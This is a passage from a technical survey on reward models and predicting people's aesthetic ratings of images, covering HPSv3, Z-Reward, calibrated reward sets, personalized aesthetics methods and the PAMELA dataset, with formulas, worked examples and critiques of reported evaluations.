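HPSv3 learns from choices, so its training data contains no ratings from which to calculate a spread. For each picture and prompt, the model outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve for the score. Ma and colleagues define the probability that a rater picks A as the average Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores the two pictures might have:

$$P(A \succ B) = \iint \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}\; \mathcal{N}(s_A; \mu_A, \sigma_A)\; \mathcal{N}(s_B; \mu_B, \sigma_B)\; ds_A\, ds_B.$$

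The loss is otherwise the same as in ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Ma and colleagues took the idea from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which introduced it for text. Only the difference between the two scores matters, which simplifies the calculation. That difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B².

Suppose A's mean score is two points higher than B's. The table shows approximately what happens when both curves get wider.

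| Standard deviation of each score | Probability that the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.30 |

Widening the curves raises the training loss slightly when the rater makes the expected choice and lowers it by more when the rater doesn't. Training therefore widens the curves of pictures that often produce surprising choices, such as a picture that sometimes beats much better ones and sometimes loses to much worse ones. Widening every curve by the same amount would have almost the same effect as shrinking all the score gaps, so the widths matter only if they differ between pictures.

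Ratings differ from the model's predictions when a picture divides people, but also when annotators mislabel it or when it is in a style the model can't score accurately. The loss treats these cases the same way.

*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialScore, which uses HPSv3-style bell curves to score whether objects are where the prompt places them. In each of its 80,000 training pairs, one picture follows the prompt and the other comes from an altered prompt, for example with an object moved from left to right. Every pair has a correct answer, so a wide curve can only mean that the picture is hard for the model to score, not that people's tastes differ.

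The mathematics does not help distinguish these cases. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model from random scores, given certain assumptions about how the scores vary. The same choices could therefore come from either fixed or random scores.

HPSv3's training data does contain some disagreement. Its 1.52 million training pairs include 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's data and 150,000 from choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The 95% agreement rule for HPSv3's own annotations didn't apply to these pairs, which make up about four in ten of the total. But a single choice doesn't show how other people would have chosen, so the model has to infer disagreement from similar pairs.

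In an ablation, a test that changes one part of a model at a time, Ma and colleagues found that predicting bell curves instead of single scores raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on their own test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. The larger gain on Pick-a-Pic suggests that bell curves help most when labels are noisy or personal. However, accuracy measures only how often the model picks the right winner. Nine to 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, so they could also have tested whether pictures with wide curves get more evenly split votes. Without such a test, a developer shouldn't treat the width of HPSv3's curves as a measure of disagreement.

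### Z-Reward's score distribution

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model from Alibaba based on the observation that visual preference is subjective and "better represented as a distribution". A large teacher model reasons in writing before it scores a picture, and a smaller student model learns to give the same scores without the reasoning.

Annotators first score each picture from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well it matches the prompt. A written rubric describes each level, with 15 to 20 example pictures. Annotators then compare pictures made from the same prompt and move scores by half a point where they see a difference. Quality controllers check the results, and only annotators whose audited accuracy is high enough contribute to the training data.

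The teacher has 27 billion parameters. For each picture, it writes several lines of reasoning, each followed by a score. Jin and colleagues read off the probability it gives to every possible score and calculate the expected score μ. If the annotated score is ŝ, the teacher's reward for one attempt includes

$$1 - \frac{|\mu - \hat{s}|}{4}.$$

An expected score of 3.5 for a picture that the annotator gave a 4 therefore earns 0.875. Another part of the reward is computed on pairs of pictures from the same prompt and is highest when the gap between the teacher's scores matches the gap between the annotated scores. Bradley–Terry training, in contrast, can keep pushing two scores apart after their order is right. The teacher's training also directly raises the probability of the annotated score, which speeds up learning.

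The student has 9 billion parameters. It is trained on the same pictures to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's. It outputs one token per score, while the reasoning takes about 750 tokens.

| Model | Agreement with human order |
|---|---|
| Large model trained only on annotated scores | 81.4% |
| Large model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0% |
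| **Z-Reward teacher** | 89.6% |
| Small model trained only on annotated scores | 74.6% |
| Small model trained like the teacher | 84.0% |
| Small model trained to reason like the teacher | 83.1% |
| **Z-Reward student** | 88.6% |

The student scores within one point of the teacher and much higher than a small model trained to reason on its own. Copying a good teacher's probabilities seems an effective way to make a reward model that needs little compute. These results come from Jin and colleagues' own test set, so they aren't comparable with HPSv3's 76.9%.

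They also don't show that the probabilities match human disagreement. Most training pictures have a score from only one annotator. A model could in principle still learn the spread from single scores. If annotators gave a 3 to 60% of pictures of some type and a 5 to the other 40%, it could learn to predict a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 5 for every such picture. But the rubric, the examples and the audits all push annotators toward one correct score, which removes much of the disagreement before training starts. Jin and colleagues describe the output as the model's uncertainty between neighbouring scores, not as a record of annotators' opinions.

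Each test picture has scores from several annotators, but Jin and colleagues drop the highest and lowest before combining them, so if only one annotator loved a picture, that score is lost. All the reported measures use the expected score, so a model with the right means but the wrong spreads would get the same results as a model with both right.

The probabilities do provide a finer score than the teacher's text, where 3.8 and 4.2 could both become 4. When Jin and colleagues read the score from the text instead, the trained teacher was less accurate.

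The generator receives even less information about the spread of ratings, because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned it by calculating how changes to its weights would raise the student's expected scores for the four qualities. A picture with the split distribution and one with all its probability on 3 both get a reward of 3, unless a developer adds a penalty for uncertainty. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, professional annotators preferred the fine-tuned generator's pictures to those from before this training by a net 41.3 percentage points, which would be about 71% of the comparisons if there were no ties. This is good evidence that Z-Reward is a useful reward, but Jin and colleagues didn't test a generator trained on a single-score model, so the result doesn't show that predicting a distribution caused the improvement.

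### Reward functions that split as raters do

Another approach keeps several reward functions, each with a consistent taste of its own. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose that the functions should disagree about as often as people do. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, then functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. For k functions with weights w that add up to 1, the predicted share is

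$$\hat{p}(A, B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if function j scores A higher and 0 if it doesn't. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the predicted share and the true share is at most ε on average.

Training requires several votes on each pair but no information about who cast them. For example, if two equal groups rank three pictures in opposite orders, A, C, B and B, C, A from best to worst, every pair splits 50–50. A single reward function has to choose a winner for each pair, which gives a squared error of 0.25, while two equally weighted functions, one for each group, give no error.

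A small set of reward functions is enough for a good approximation. Suppose k raters are drawn at random and each one's preferences serve as a reward function. If the true share of raters who prefer one image in a pair is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which can't exceed 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions must therefore have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that for an allowed average squared error of ε, the number of functions required grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are. Their proof doesn't show how to find the functions, and they also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

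They therefore add reward models to the set one at a time. The first learns to predict the share of votes for each answer. Each later one learns from the remaining errors, and the method then recalculates all the weights. They tested this with up to eight models on four datasets of paired texts. Three have votes from people, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair, and the fourth uses scores from ten models instead.

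Sets of two to four models often had a lower error than any single reward function could reach, and the gains tapered off at around six. But in this comparison, the single function only predicts a winner for each pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model also gives a probability, and if it predicts 0.6 for a pair that splits 60–40, its error is zero. The experiments show that a set can reproduce split votes, but not that it does so better than one well-calibrated model. The advantage of a set is that a developer can train a separate generator on each function. The developer could then show users several results, let them pick a generator, or choose a generator at random in proportion to its weight. Halpern and colleagues suggest random choice for creative uses such as image generation, although they tested only text.

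Matching the votes on every pair doesn't guarantee the right favourites. In the example with three pictures, one reward function could rank them B, A, C and the other C, A, B, instead of matching the true groups. Every pair would still split 50–50, so the set would be perfectly calibrated. But generators trained on these two functions would aim for B and C, and neither would aim for A, the favourite of half the people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous votes on pairs can't rule this out. They suggest asking people to rank several answers or pick the best one. Knowing which votes came from the same person would also help.

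Even a perfect set would have some measured error, because the observed share of votes differs from the true share by chance. If four people vote on a pair that truly splits 60–40, the expected squared error is 0.24/4 = 0.06. A developer can estimate this error from the votes and subtract it, but not when each pair has only one vote, as in much image preference data. HPSv3's original annotations, with at least nine votes per pair, would suit the method better than the filtered version.

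### How to check a predicted spread

A developer can first check whether the model is calibrated. If it is, then among all the pictures for which it predicts that 30% of people will give a 4 or 5, about 30% of new ratings will be 4s or 5s. This test is necessary but easy to pass, because a model that predicts the dataset's overall histogram for every picture also passes.

The new ratings should come from people whose ratings were not in the training data, because a model trained on 50 people may learn how those 50 happen to disagree. One way to score the model is to average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each new rating, so lower scores are better. For the split picture, predicting the true histogram gives an expected score of 1.19, and predicting the rescaled bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 1.84.

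A constant-variance baseline shows whether the model has learned which pictures people disagree about. The developer keeps the model's predicted means, replaces all its predicted spreads with one typical value, and scores the result on the same ratings. If the original model doesn't score clearly better, its predicted spreads are no more useful than that single value.

A stricter baseline predicts the spread from the mean. Talebi and Milanfar observed that AVA's photographs have wider spreads when their average rating is very high or very low. In LIVE, a set of phone photographs, spreads are wider when the average rating is near the middle. In either dataset, a model could predict spreads better than a constant does just by predicting means well.

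When few people rate each picture, even a perfect model of the spread can have a low correlation with the measured spread. With 15 ratings per picture, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about 19%. If the true standard deviations differ between pictures by only about 15%, a perfect model's correlation with the measured ones would be about 0.62. With 200 ratings per picture, it would be about 0.95. Splitting the raters into two random halves and comparing their spreads gives a rough estimate of this limit for any dataset.

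To test the spread predicted by a model fitted to choices, such as HPSv3, the developer needs image pairs with many votes each. Among pairs with the same gap between mean scores, those with wider predicted score curves should have more evenly split votes. This test is probably hard to pass, since the models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained to predict disagreement about texts identified divisive pairs only somewhat better than chance.

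A model can pass all of these checks by predicting noise. For example, if raters clicked carelessly on cluttered pictures, those pictures would have wider histograms for new raters too. To find out how much of a predicted spread is taste, the developer needs to ask the same people to rate some of the pictures twice.

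## Predicting one person's ratings of photographs and artworks

Most methods for predicting one person's ratings start from a model of the average rating, because a network can't learn what makes a good photograph from a few dozen ratings.

### Learning how a user differs from the average

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized Image Aesthetics*, trained a network to predict average ratings in FLICKR-AES, using photographs rated by 173 people. Another 37 people played the part of new users, and none of their photographs appeared in the training data. For each new user, the method has four steps:

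1. Subtract the generic score from each of the user's ratings. The difference is the residual.
2. Describe each photograph with 20 numbers. Ten measure aesthetic attributes such as vivid colour and symmetry, and ten measure how well the photograph fits ten categories of content.
3. Train a small regression model to predict the residual from these numbers.
4. Score a new photograph by adding its predicted residual to its generic score.

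This can work only if residuals follow a pattern. Ren and colleagues compared 111 raters with two artificial ones, whose ratings were the average plus random noise. Every real rater's residuals correlated more strongly with the 20 numbers than the artificial raters' did. One person, for example, rated landscapes higher and crowds lower than other people did.

The method improved only slightly on the generic scores, whose Spearman correlation with a test user's ratings averaged 0.514. It raised this correlation by 0.006 with 10 ratings from the user and by 0.039 with 100. The generic score was essential, because when a regression model predicted ratings directly from the 20 numbers, its correlation was lower than that of the generic score alone, by 0.352 with 10 ratings and 0.176 with 100.

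Ren and colleagues also tested ways to choose which photographs a user should rate. Their method picks photographs that look unlike those the user has already rated, but it allows closer matches to ones with large residuals, where there is more to learn. It beat random choice and three other selection methods.

### A worked example

Suppose Dina rates ten photographs from 1 to 5, half of them with vivid colours and half with muted ones.

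| Colours | Generic score | Dina's rating | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 4.2 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Vivid | 3.8 | 2 | −1.8 |
| Vivid | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Vivid | 3.0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Vivid | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Muted | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Muted | 3.6 | 3 | −0.6 |
| Muted | 3.2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Muted | 2.8 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Muted | 2.4 | 2 | −0.4 |

Dina's average residual is −0.8, so the simplest personal model subtracts 0.8 from every generic score. This offset cuts the mean squared error from 1.08 to 0.44, but it can't change the ranking because every score falls by the same amount. Dina gave the two photographs different ratings in 33 of the 45 possible pairs. The model orders 25 of those 33 pairs correctly, with or without the offset.

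Now let v be +1 for vivid photographs and −1 for muted ones. The average residual is −1.4 for vivid photographs and −0.2 for muted ones, so the best fit for a generic score g is

$$\hat{r} = g - 0.8 - 0.6v.$$

The error drops to 0.08 and all 33 pairs are in the right order. The attribute weight can also reverse the order of new photographs. Suppose a vivid photograph has a generic score of 3.9 and a muted one has 3.4. The offset alone predicts ratings of 3.1 and 2.6, while the full formula predicts 2.5 and 3.2.

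The model would be less accurate on new photographs than on the ten it was fitted to. With 20 attributes instead of one, an unrestricted linear model could match all ten ratings exactly, including any careless ones. Methods for small amounts of data therefore have to limit how much a few ratings can change the predictions.

*What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) shows the effect of an offset in real data. Ryu and Yanaka had Qwen3-VL 4B, a language model that accepts images, score photographs from PARA, then corrected its scores by each user's average error over 100 ratings. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the user's average rating. The correction raised R² from −1.28 to −0.67, while the Spearman correlation stayed at 0.570.

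Offsets can still raise a correlation calculated over several people's pooled ratings, because they shift predictions down for harsh raters and up for generous ones. Ryu and Yanaka therefore calculate the correlation separately for each user and average the results.

### Finding a better starting point

A developer can also fine-tune the whole generic network on a user's ratings, but a network with millions of weights may memorize those ratings. Meta-learning searches for starting weights from which a little fine-tuning works well for most people.

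It treats each person in the training data as a separate task and splits their ratings into two sets. The network with starting weights θ takes a small step to reduce its error on person u's first set:

$$\theta_u = \theta - \eta \nabla L_u^{\text{first}}(\theta).$$

Here L is the error and η is the step size. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the adapted networks' total error on everyone's second set, which is the sum of L_u^second(θ_u) over all people. Adapting the network to a new user takes only the small step. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to aesthetic ratings in *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via Meta-Learning With Bilevel Gradient Optimization*.

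The number of people in a dataset limits how well meta-learning works, because each person is one task and more ratings from the same person don't add tasks. Yun and Choo (2024), in *Scaling Up Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Task Vector Customization*, point out that meta-learning often needs more than 10,000 tasks, while the datasets they considered have fewer than 500 people each.

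### Adding personality and experience

Yang and colleagues, who created PARA, tested whether questionnaire answers improve predictions. They trained a generic network and fine-tuned it for 40 test users. In some versions, they multiplied the network's last-layer outputs by information about the user. The personality scores came from a ten-question test. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the users' ratings of 50 other photographs.

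| Information about the user | No ratings | 10 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.695 |
| Photography experience | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.698 |
| Art experience | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.698 |
| Personality | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.705 |

Ten ratings made almost no difference, while 100 ratings added 0.014 and personality scores added 0.010. A newer network without any information about the user reached 0.690, so personality scores helped about as much as a better image model.

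How a model uses these details matters. If it learns only that photography experts give lower scores, it subtracts the same amount from every photograph, which is just an offset. To change an expert's ranking, it has to learn that experts dislike some kinds of photograph more than others. In its simplest form, such an interaction model is

$$\hat{r} = g + \sum_i \sum_j W_{ij}\, a_i\, t_j,$$

where a is a list of the photograph's attributes, t is a list of the user's traits and W contains learned weights. A weight of −0.5 for vivid colour and photography expertise would lower an expert's predicted rating of a vivid photograph by half a point and leave other predictions alone.

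In *Learning Personalized Image Aesthetics from Subjective and Objective Attributes* (2021), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also argue that taste depends on properties of both the user and the image. *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via Multi-Attribute Interactive Reasoning* (2022) introduced PIAA-MIR, which predicts a photograph's attributes and spread of ratings, computes interactions between those attributes and the user's traits, and combines the results into a personal score. A later model, PIAA-ICI, also represents relationships among the photograph's attributes and among the user's traits.

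Users' traits may still mostly shift all of a person's predicted scores up or down by the same amount. Ryu and Yanaka trained PIAA-ICI on 238 people from PARA, then fine-tuned it for each of 200 others with 100 ratings. Including the traits raised R² from 0.392 to 0.424 but left the average Spearman correlation almost unchanged (0.620 without them and 0.619 with them), so the predicted scores improved but the ranking did not.

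### Mixing models trained on different datasets

Yun and Choo's method can learn from datasets that don't record who gave each rating. They fine-tuned copies of the same CLIP network on six datasets of average ratings, including AVA and two that measure technical quality. The copy that best matched a user's ratings varied from user to user, even before any personalization.

Subtracting the original weights from a copy's weights gives a task vector, which describes how training on that dataset changed the network. A personal model adds some amount of each task vector to the original weights. For layer l, its weights are

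$$\theta^{l} = \theta^{l}_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i^{l}\, \tau_i^{l},$$

where τ is a task vector and α says how much of it to add. Fine-tuning for a user changes only the α values. The larger of Yun and Choo's two networks has 296 layers by their count, which makes 1,776 values to learn instead of many millions.

The α values start slightly higher for copies whose scores already match the user's ratings. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of photographs the user has rated. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this loss, so the method learns only a ranking.

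Yun and Choo tested it on REAL-CUR, the set of personal photo albums, which were not in any of the six training datasets. The average correlation was 0.577 with 10 ratings and 0.621 with 100, compared with 0.495 and 0.599 for the best earlier method. The advantage was largest with few ratings, as expected when there are few values to learn. But Yun and Choo also trained on 415,043 images from the six datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task vectors.

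### Choosing informative pictures and borrowing from similar people

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduced PRAC in *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*. PRAC uses a user's ratings to find other people with similar taste. The researchers first trained a vision-language model to predict the spread of ratings for each photograph. PRAC then personalizes that model in three stages.

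**Choosing photographs.** PRAC gives each candidate photograph a score for how much it might reveal about the user:

$$P = 0.7\,\sigma + 0.3\,D.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predicted ratings. D is how much the prediction changes when PRAC adds a description of the user's age, personality and experience to the model's prompt. The user rates the 10 or 100 photographs with the highest scores.

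PRAC fine-tunes an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on a user's ratings. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of these weights and uses these sensitivities to describe the user's taste. It does the same for everyone in the training data, then looks for people whose descriptions are similar to the user's.

PRAC merges the adapters of six people whose descriptions resemble the user's but differ from one another. It averages these adapters, giving more weight to the people most like the user. The published formula leaves the user's own adapter out of this average, so the user's ratings determine only whose adapters PRAC uses and how much each counts.

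On PARA, fine-tuning on randomly chosen photographs gave a correlation of 0.634 with 10 ratings and 0.672 with 100. Choosing the photographs deliberately raised these figures to 0.640 and 0.701, and merging in other people's adapters raised them further to 0.707 and 0.733. With 10 ratings, nearly all the gain came from merging, which suggests that small groups share part of what looks like private taste. But averaging six adapters also cancels out some of their errors, and only a comparison with adapters from six randomly chosen people would show how much the matching matters.

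Choosing which photographs to train on can also make the test easier. Test users in FLICKR-AES rated 137 photographs on average, so if a developer trains on the 100 most divisive ones, about 37 remain for testing, and people mostly agree about those. Ren and colleagues warned about this when they tested their own selection method on the photographs it hadn't picked.

### Current results

The table gives published correlations for unseen users, with 10 or 100 ratings from each.

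| Method | PARA, 10 | PARA, 100 | FLICKR-AES, 10 | FLICKR-AES, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic score plus predicted residual | – | – | 0.520 | 0.553 |
| Fine-tuned generic model | 0.681 | 0.695 | – | – |
| Meta-learning | 0.688 | 0.698 | 0.561 | 0.669 |
| Fine-tuning with personality scores | 0.691 | 0.705 | – | – |
| PIAA-MIR | 0.702 | 0.716 | – | – |
| PIAA-ICI | – | 0.739 | – | – |
| Task vectors | – | – | 0.668 | 0.748 |
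| PRAC | 0.707 | 0.733 | 0.692 | 0.778 |

Yang, Gu and colleagues present PRAC as the best method on PARA, but their comparison leaves out PIAA-ICI. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt PIAA-ICI, it scored 0.732, about the same as PRAC, though the test users may have differed. For FLICKR-AES, Yang, Gu and colleagues list Ren and colleagues' method at 0.513 and 0.524, but those results belong to another method that Ren and colleagues used for comparison. The table above gives the correct results.

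PARA leaves little room for personalization because its raters mostly agree with the average. With 100 ratings from each person, the best result's correlation is only about 0.04 higher than that of a fine-tuned generic model. Chen and colleagues also warn that some tests leak information. Developers often split the data by photograph to train the generic model and by person to test the personal one, so the generic model may have been trained on the average ratings of the test photographs.

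LAPIS, the dataset of artworks, has fewer results, and they are less encouraging for specialized models. Ryu and Yanaka fine-tuned PIAA-ICI, already trained on PARA, with 100 LAPIS ratings from each user. Its correlation was only 0.206, while ridge regression on the hidden states of a general vision-language model reached 0.568. On PARA, the two were nearly equal, at 0.620 and 0.611. A personal model built from photographs may therefore not work well for developers whose users will rate paintings.

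### Why group averages are a poor guide to individuals

Most of these methods start from average ratings and adapt to individuals. Chen and colleagues argue on geometric grounds that it is easier to start from individuals and work toward the average.

Suppose a model describes a person's education with two numbers, (1, 0) for a graduate and (0, 1) for anyone else. A group that is 60% graduates is then (0.6, 0.4), the average of its members. A group's rating histogram is likewise the average of its members' histograms, each containing one rating. If each person is a point, every group average lies inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Individuals like the graduate at (1, 0) are at the hull's corners.

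A model trained only on group averages is therefore fitted only to data from the middle of the shape, and it has to extrapolate to predict an individual's rating. Suppose a picture's mean rating is 3.0 in groups with 50% graduates and 3.1 in groups with 60%. A straight line through those points predicts 3.5 for a graduate. If the second mean had been 3.15 by chance, the line would predict 3.75, so an error of 0.05 in the data would change the prediction by 0.25. A model trained on individuals only has to interpolate between them to predict a group's average.

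Chen and colleagues also prove that if a model makes the same prediction for everyone, its error on the group average can't exceed its average error on individuals. For example, a score of 3 for the neon portrait matched the group average exactly but differed from most members' ratings.

To test the argument, they added personal traits to NIMA, the network that predicts a histogram of ratings. They trained it on either group averages or individual ratings and tested each version on both.

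| Training data | PARA, averages | PARA, individuals | LAPIS, averages | LAPIS, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 0.883 | 0.514 | 0.808 | 0.392 |
| Averages of random subgroups | 0.875 | 0.650 | 0.807 | 0.434 |
| Individual ratings | 0.844 | 0.708 | 0.787 | 0.673 |

The model trained on individual ratings lost little accuracy when predicting averages, but the model trained on averages predicted individual ratings poorly. On PARA, that second model did worse than NIMA without traits, which reached 0.570. Traits can make a model less accurate if it was trained only on traits averaged over about 25 people, since those averages hardly vary from one photograph to the next.

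The middle row shows the effect of a simple change to training. For each picture, Chen and colleagues drew random subgroups of raters, from two people up to everyone, and trained on each subgroup's average traits and ratings. The averages of small subgroups lie closer to the corners of the hull. On PARA, the correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.514 to 0.650. They describe this as a 20.9% improvement, which is relative to the new figure, but the increase over the old figure is 26%. The gain on LAPIS was much smaller.

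These tests used people whose other ratings were in the training data, roughly 1,500 per person on PARA and nearly 300 on LAPIS. On PARA, the model also received five personality scores, each sorted into ten bins. That allows 100,000 combinations for 438 people, so a profile could come close to identifying one person. The bottom row therefore shows how well a model can learn the taste of people in its training data, but doesn't show how much a stranger's profile reveals about theirs.

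The geometric argument doesn't extend to people absent from the training data either. When Chen and colleagues kept an entire demographic group out of training, models trained on average ratings predicted that group's individual ratings about as well as models trained on individual ratings. The held-out people may lie outside the hull of everyone in the training data, in which case both models would have to extrapolate.

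### Which groups differ most

The same experiments show that the choice of raters changes the average rating. Models trained without one demographic group's ratings predicted that group's average ratings with correlations from 0.486 to 0.835 on PARA and from 0.292 to 0.746 on LAPIS. Predictions were worst for groups whose ratings differed most from everyone else's.

Chen and colleagues used a version of the Gini index to measure how well each trait separates people with different rating patterns. Lower values mean better separation.

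| Trait | PARA | LAPIS |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.461 | 0.423 |
| Photography experience | 0.495 | – |
| Art experience | 0.550 | – |
| Best questions on art knowledge and interest | – | 0.456 |
| Age | 0.553 | 0.489 |
| Gender | 0.677 | 0.770 |

Education was the strongest factor in both datasets, and gender was the weakest in the table. In the abstract of the conference version, Chen and colleagues don't rank education above experience with photography and art.

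That caution seems wise because some of the groups are tiny. People with doctorates account for 1.5% of the LAPIS data, and people with only primary education for 0.9%. Each artwork has about 24 ratings, so the average for such a group is usually one person's rating, if there is one. Single ratings are much harder to predict than averages, and they look less like everyone else's histogram even when tastes are the same. Small groups could therefore seem to have unusual taste just because they are small. This problem affects gender least, because gender divides people into two large groups. A fairer comparison would use samples of equal size from every group.

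### How much a profile reveals

Even a real difference between groups may do little to predict one person's ratings. Suppose art experts rate an abstract painting half a point higher than beginners do on average, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random expert will rate the painting higher than a random beginner only 59% of the time. The results on PARA are consistent with this, since personality scores added only 0.010 to the correlation and PIAA-ICI ranked photographs no better when given users' traits.

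Vision-language models bring a further risk because a developer can describe a user in the prompt and have the model guess that person's ratings. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested 19 such models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They asked each model to judge the quality, beauty and emotional effect of PARA's photographs, with and without a rater's age, gender or education in the prompt.

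When judging beauty without any description, 17 of the 19 models matched women's ratings better than men's. The same number matched people aged 22 to 25 better than other age groups, and university graduates better than people with less education.

Describing a person's demographic group in the prompt changed the models' answers, but not always toward the answers people in that group had given. Adding gender to the prompt for the emotion task made Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers less similar to women's, by 0.378, and more similar to men's, by 0.027. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted fear more often for women, younger people and people with less education. Larger models' answers generally varied less between groups.

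Li and colleagues' bias measures count any difference between groups as stereotyping, even if the groups really differ. Their comparison with human answers is more informative because it shows that a description can make a model's guesses about a group less accurate. A personal model that relies on such guesses could keep showing a woman pictures that fit its assumptions about women instead of her own taste.

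The damage from a false stereotype depends on how the developer uses the profile. PRAC uses it only to help choose which photographs to ask the user to rate, so a false stereotype may waste some of those ratings but doesn't directly set the predictions.

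## Reward models of one user's taste in generated images

Methods for photographs and paintings need some changes to score generated pictures, because generated pictures come with a prompt, their typical quality changes every year, and people click on them more often than they rate them.

Someone may reject a generated picture because they dislike its colours or because it doesn't match their prompt, whereas a low score for a photograph means they dislike something about it. If Dina asks for a red door and rejects a picture of a blue one, a personal reward model without the prompt could learn that she dislikes blue doors. The prompt also fixes most of the subject, so knowing that Dina loves landscapes doesn't help a model choose between 20 pictures of the same lake.

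Old ratings become less useful as generators improve. Someone who compared two pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion may have picked the one with fewer mangled fingers, which reveals little about their choice between two pictures without visible defects. Maerten and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained on old pictures may steer newer generators back toward old defects.

People produce plenty of data about their choices through ordinary use of image generators. In *ImageGem*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected records from 57,000 users, who had written 3 million prompts, generated 5 million pictures and built 242,000 small add-ons that adapt a generator to a style or subject. Such records can be ambiguous, because a user with 200 pictures of castles is interested in castles but may have disliked most of the results. Pairwise choices show preferences more clearly.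 *ICG* (2026), which describes a system for generating cover images, turns users' interactions into pairwise choices and trains a reward model on them, excluding users with fewer than six interactions.

### The PAMELA dataset

Maerten and colleagues collected ratings instead, on images from two generators released in 2025, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. They generated 1,977 artworks, using prompts from the LAPIS dataset, and 3,100 photographic images of subjects such as architecture, food and fashion. The prompts vary style and subject separately, so a model can learn to distinguish someone's liking for a style, such as watercolour, from their liking for a subject, such as boats.

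Raters saw one picture at a time with its prompt and moved a slider marked from "bad" to "excellent". The instructions asked them to consider how beautiful the picture was and how much they liked it, which invites personal taste more than a question about quality would. Each picture got about 15 ratings. Maerten and colleagues don't report showing any rater the same picture twice, so nobody can calculate how much of the disagreement is stable taste or how accurately a perfect personal model would predict the ratings.

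They split the 69,904 ratings by picture and by person:

| | Users | Pictures | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 156 | 3,554 | 50,222 |
| Validation, seen users | 82 | 609 | 6,551 |
| Test, seen users | 82 | 914 | 9,735 |
| Validation, unseen users | 16 | 513 | 926 |
| Test, unseen users | 27 | 914 | 2,470 |

The 82 seen users also appear in the training data, but none of the test pictures do, so the model can't have learned the pictures' average ratings. This avoids the leak that Chen and colleagues found in some tests on photographs. The weak point is that the test has only 27 unseen users, so a few unusual people can shift the results.

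### How the PAMELA predictor works

The predictor turns everything it receives into lists of numbers of the same length:

- An image encoder, SigLIP2, produces one for the picture and one for the prompt.
- A text encoder with 8 billion parameters produces one for a description of the picture's subject, style and mood, and one for a description of the user, such as age and gender.
- A lookup table holds one for each training user. This user embedding starts without any meaning, and training adjusts it to capture whatever the other inputs don't explain about that person's ratings.

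A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, combines these lists and outputs one score. Training changes only this transformer and the user embeddings, not the two large encoders. Maerten and colleagues trained on PAMELA, LAPIS and PARA together, partly because paintings and photographs don't go out of date the way generated pictures do.

A new user has no entry in the table, so the predictor builds one from similar people. It first computes a profile for every training user and for the new one:

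$$\mathbf{p}_u = \frac{\sum_i r_{ui}\,\mathbf{v}_i}{\sum_i r_{ui}}.$$

Here **v** is the image encoder's list of numbers for picture i, and r is the user's rating of it. The profile is an average of the pictures the user rated, and pictures with higher ratings count for more. The predictor then finds the K training users with the most similar profiles and averages their embeddings **e**:

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\exp(s_1/\tau)\,\mathbf{e}_1 + \dots + \exp(s_K/\tau)\,\mathbf{e}_K}{\exp(s_1/\tau) + \dots + \exp(s_K/\tau)}.$$

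Here, s is the cosine similarity between the new user's profile and a neighbour's, which is 1 when the two profiles point in the same direction. A smaller τ gives more weight to the closest match. Maerten and colleagues used 15 ratings from the new user, K = 5 and τ = 0.1.

This profile has a weakness, which shows up when we rewrite it for a user with M ratings that average r̄:

$$\mathbf{p}_u = \bar{\mathbf{v}}_u + \frac{1}{M\bar{r}_u}\sum_i (r_{ui} - \bar{r}_u)\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

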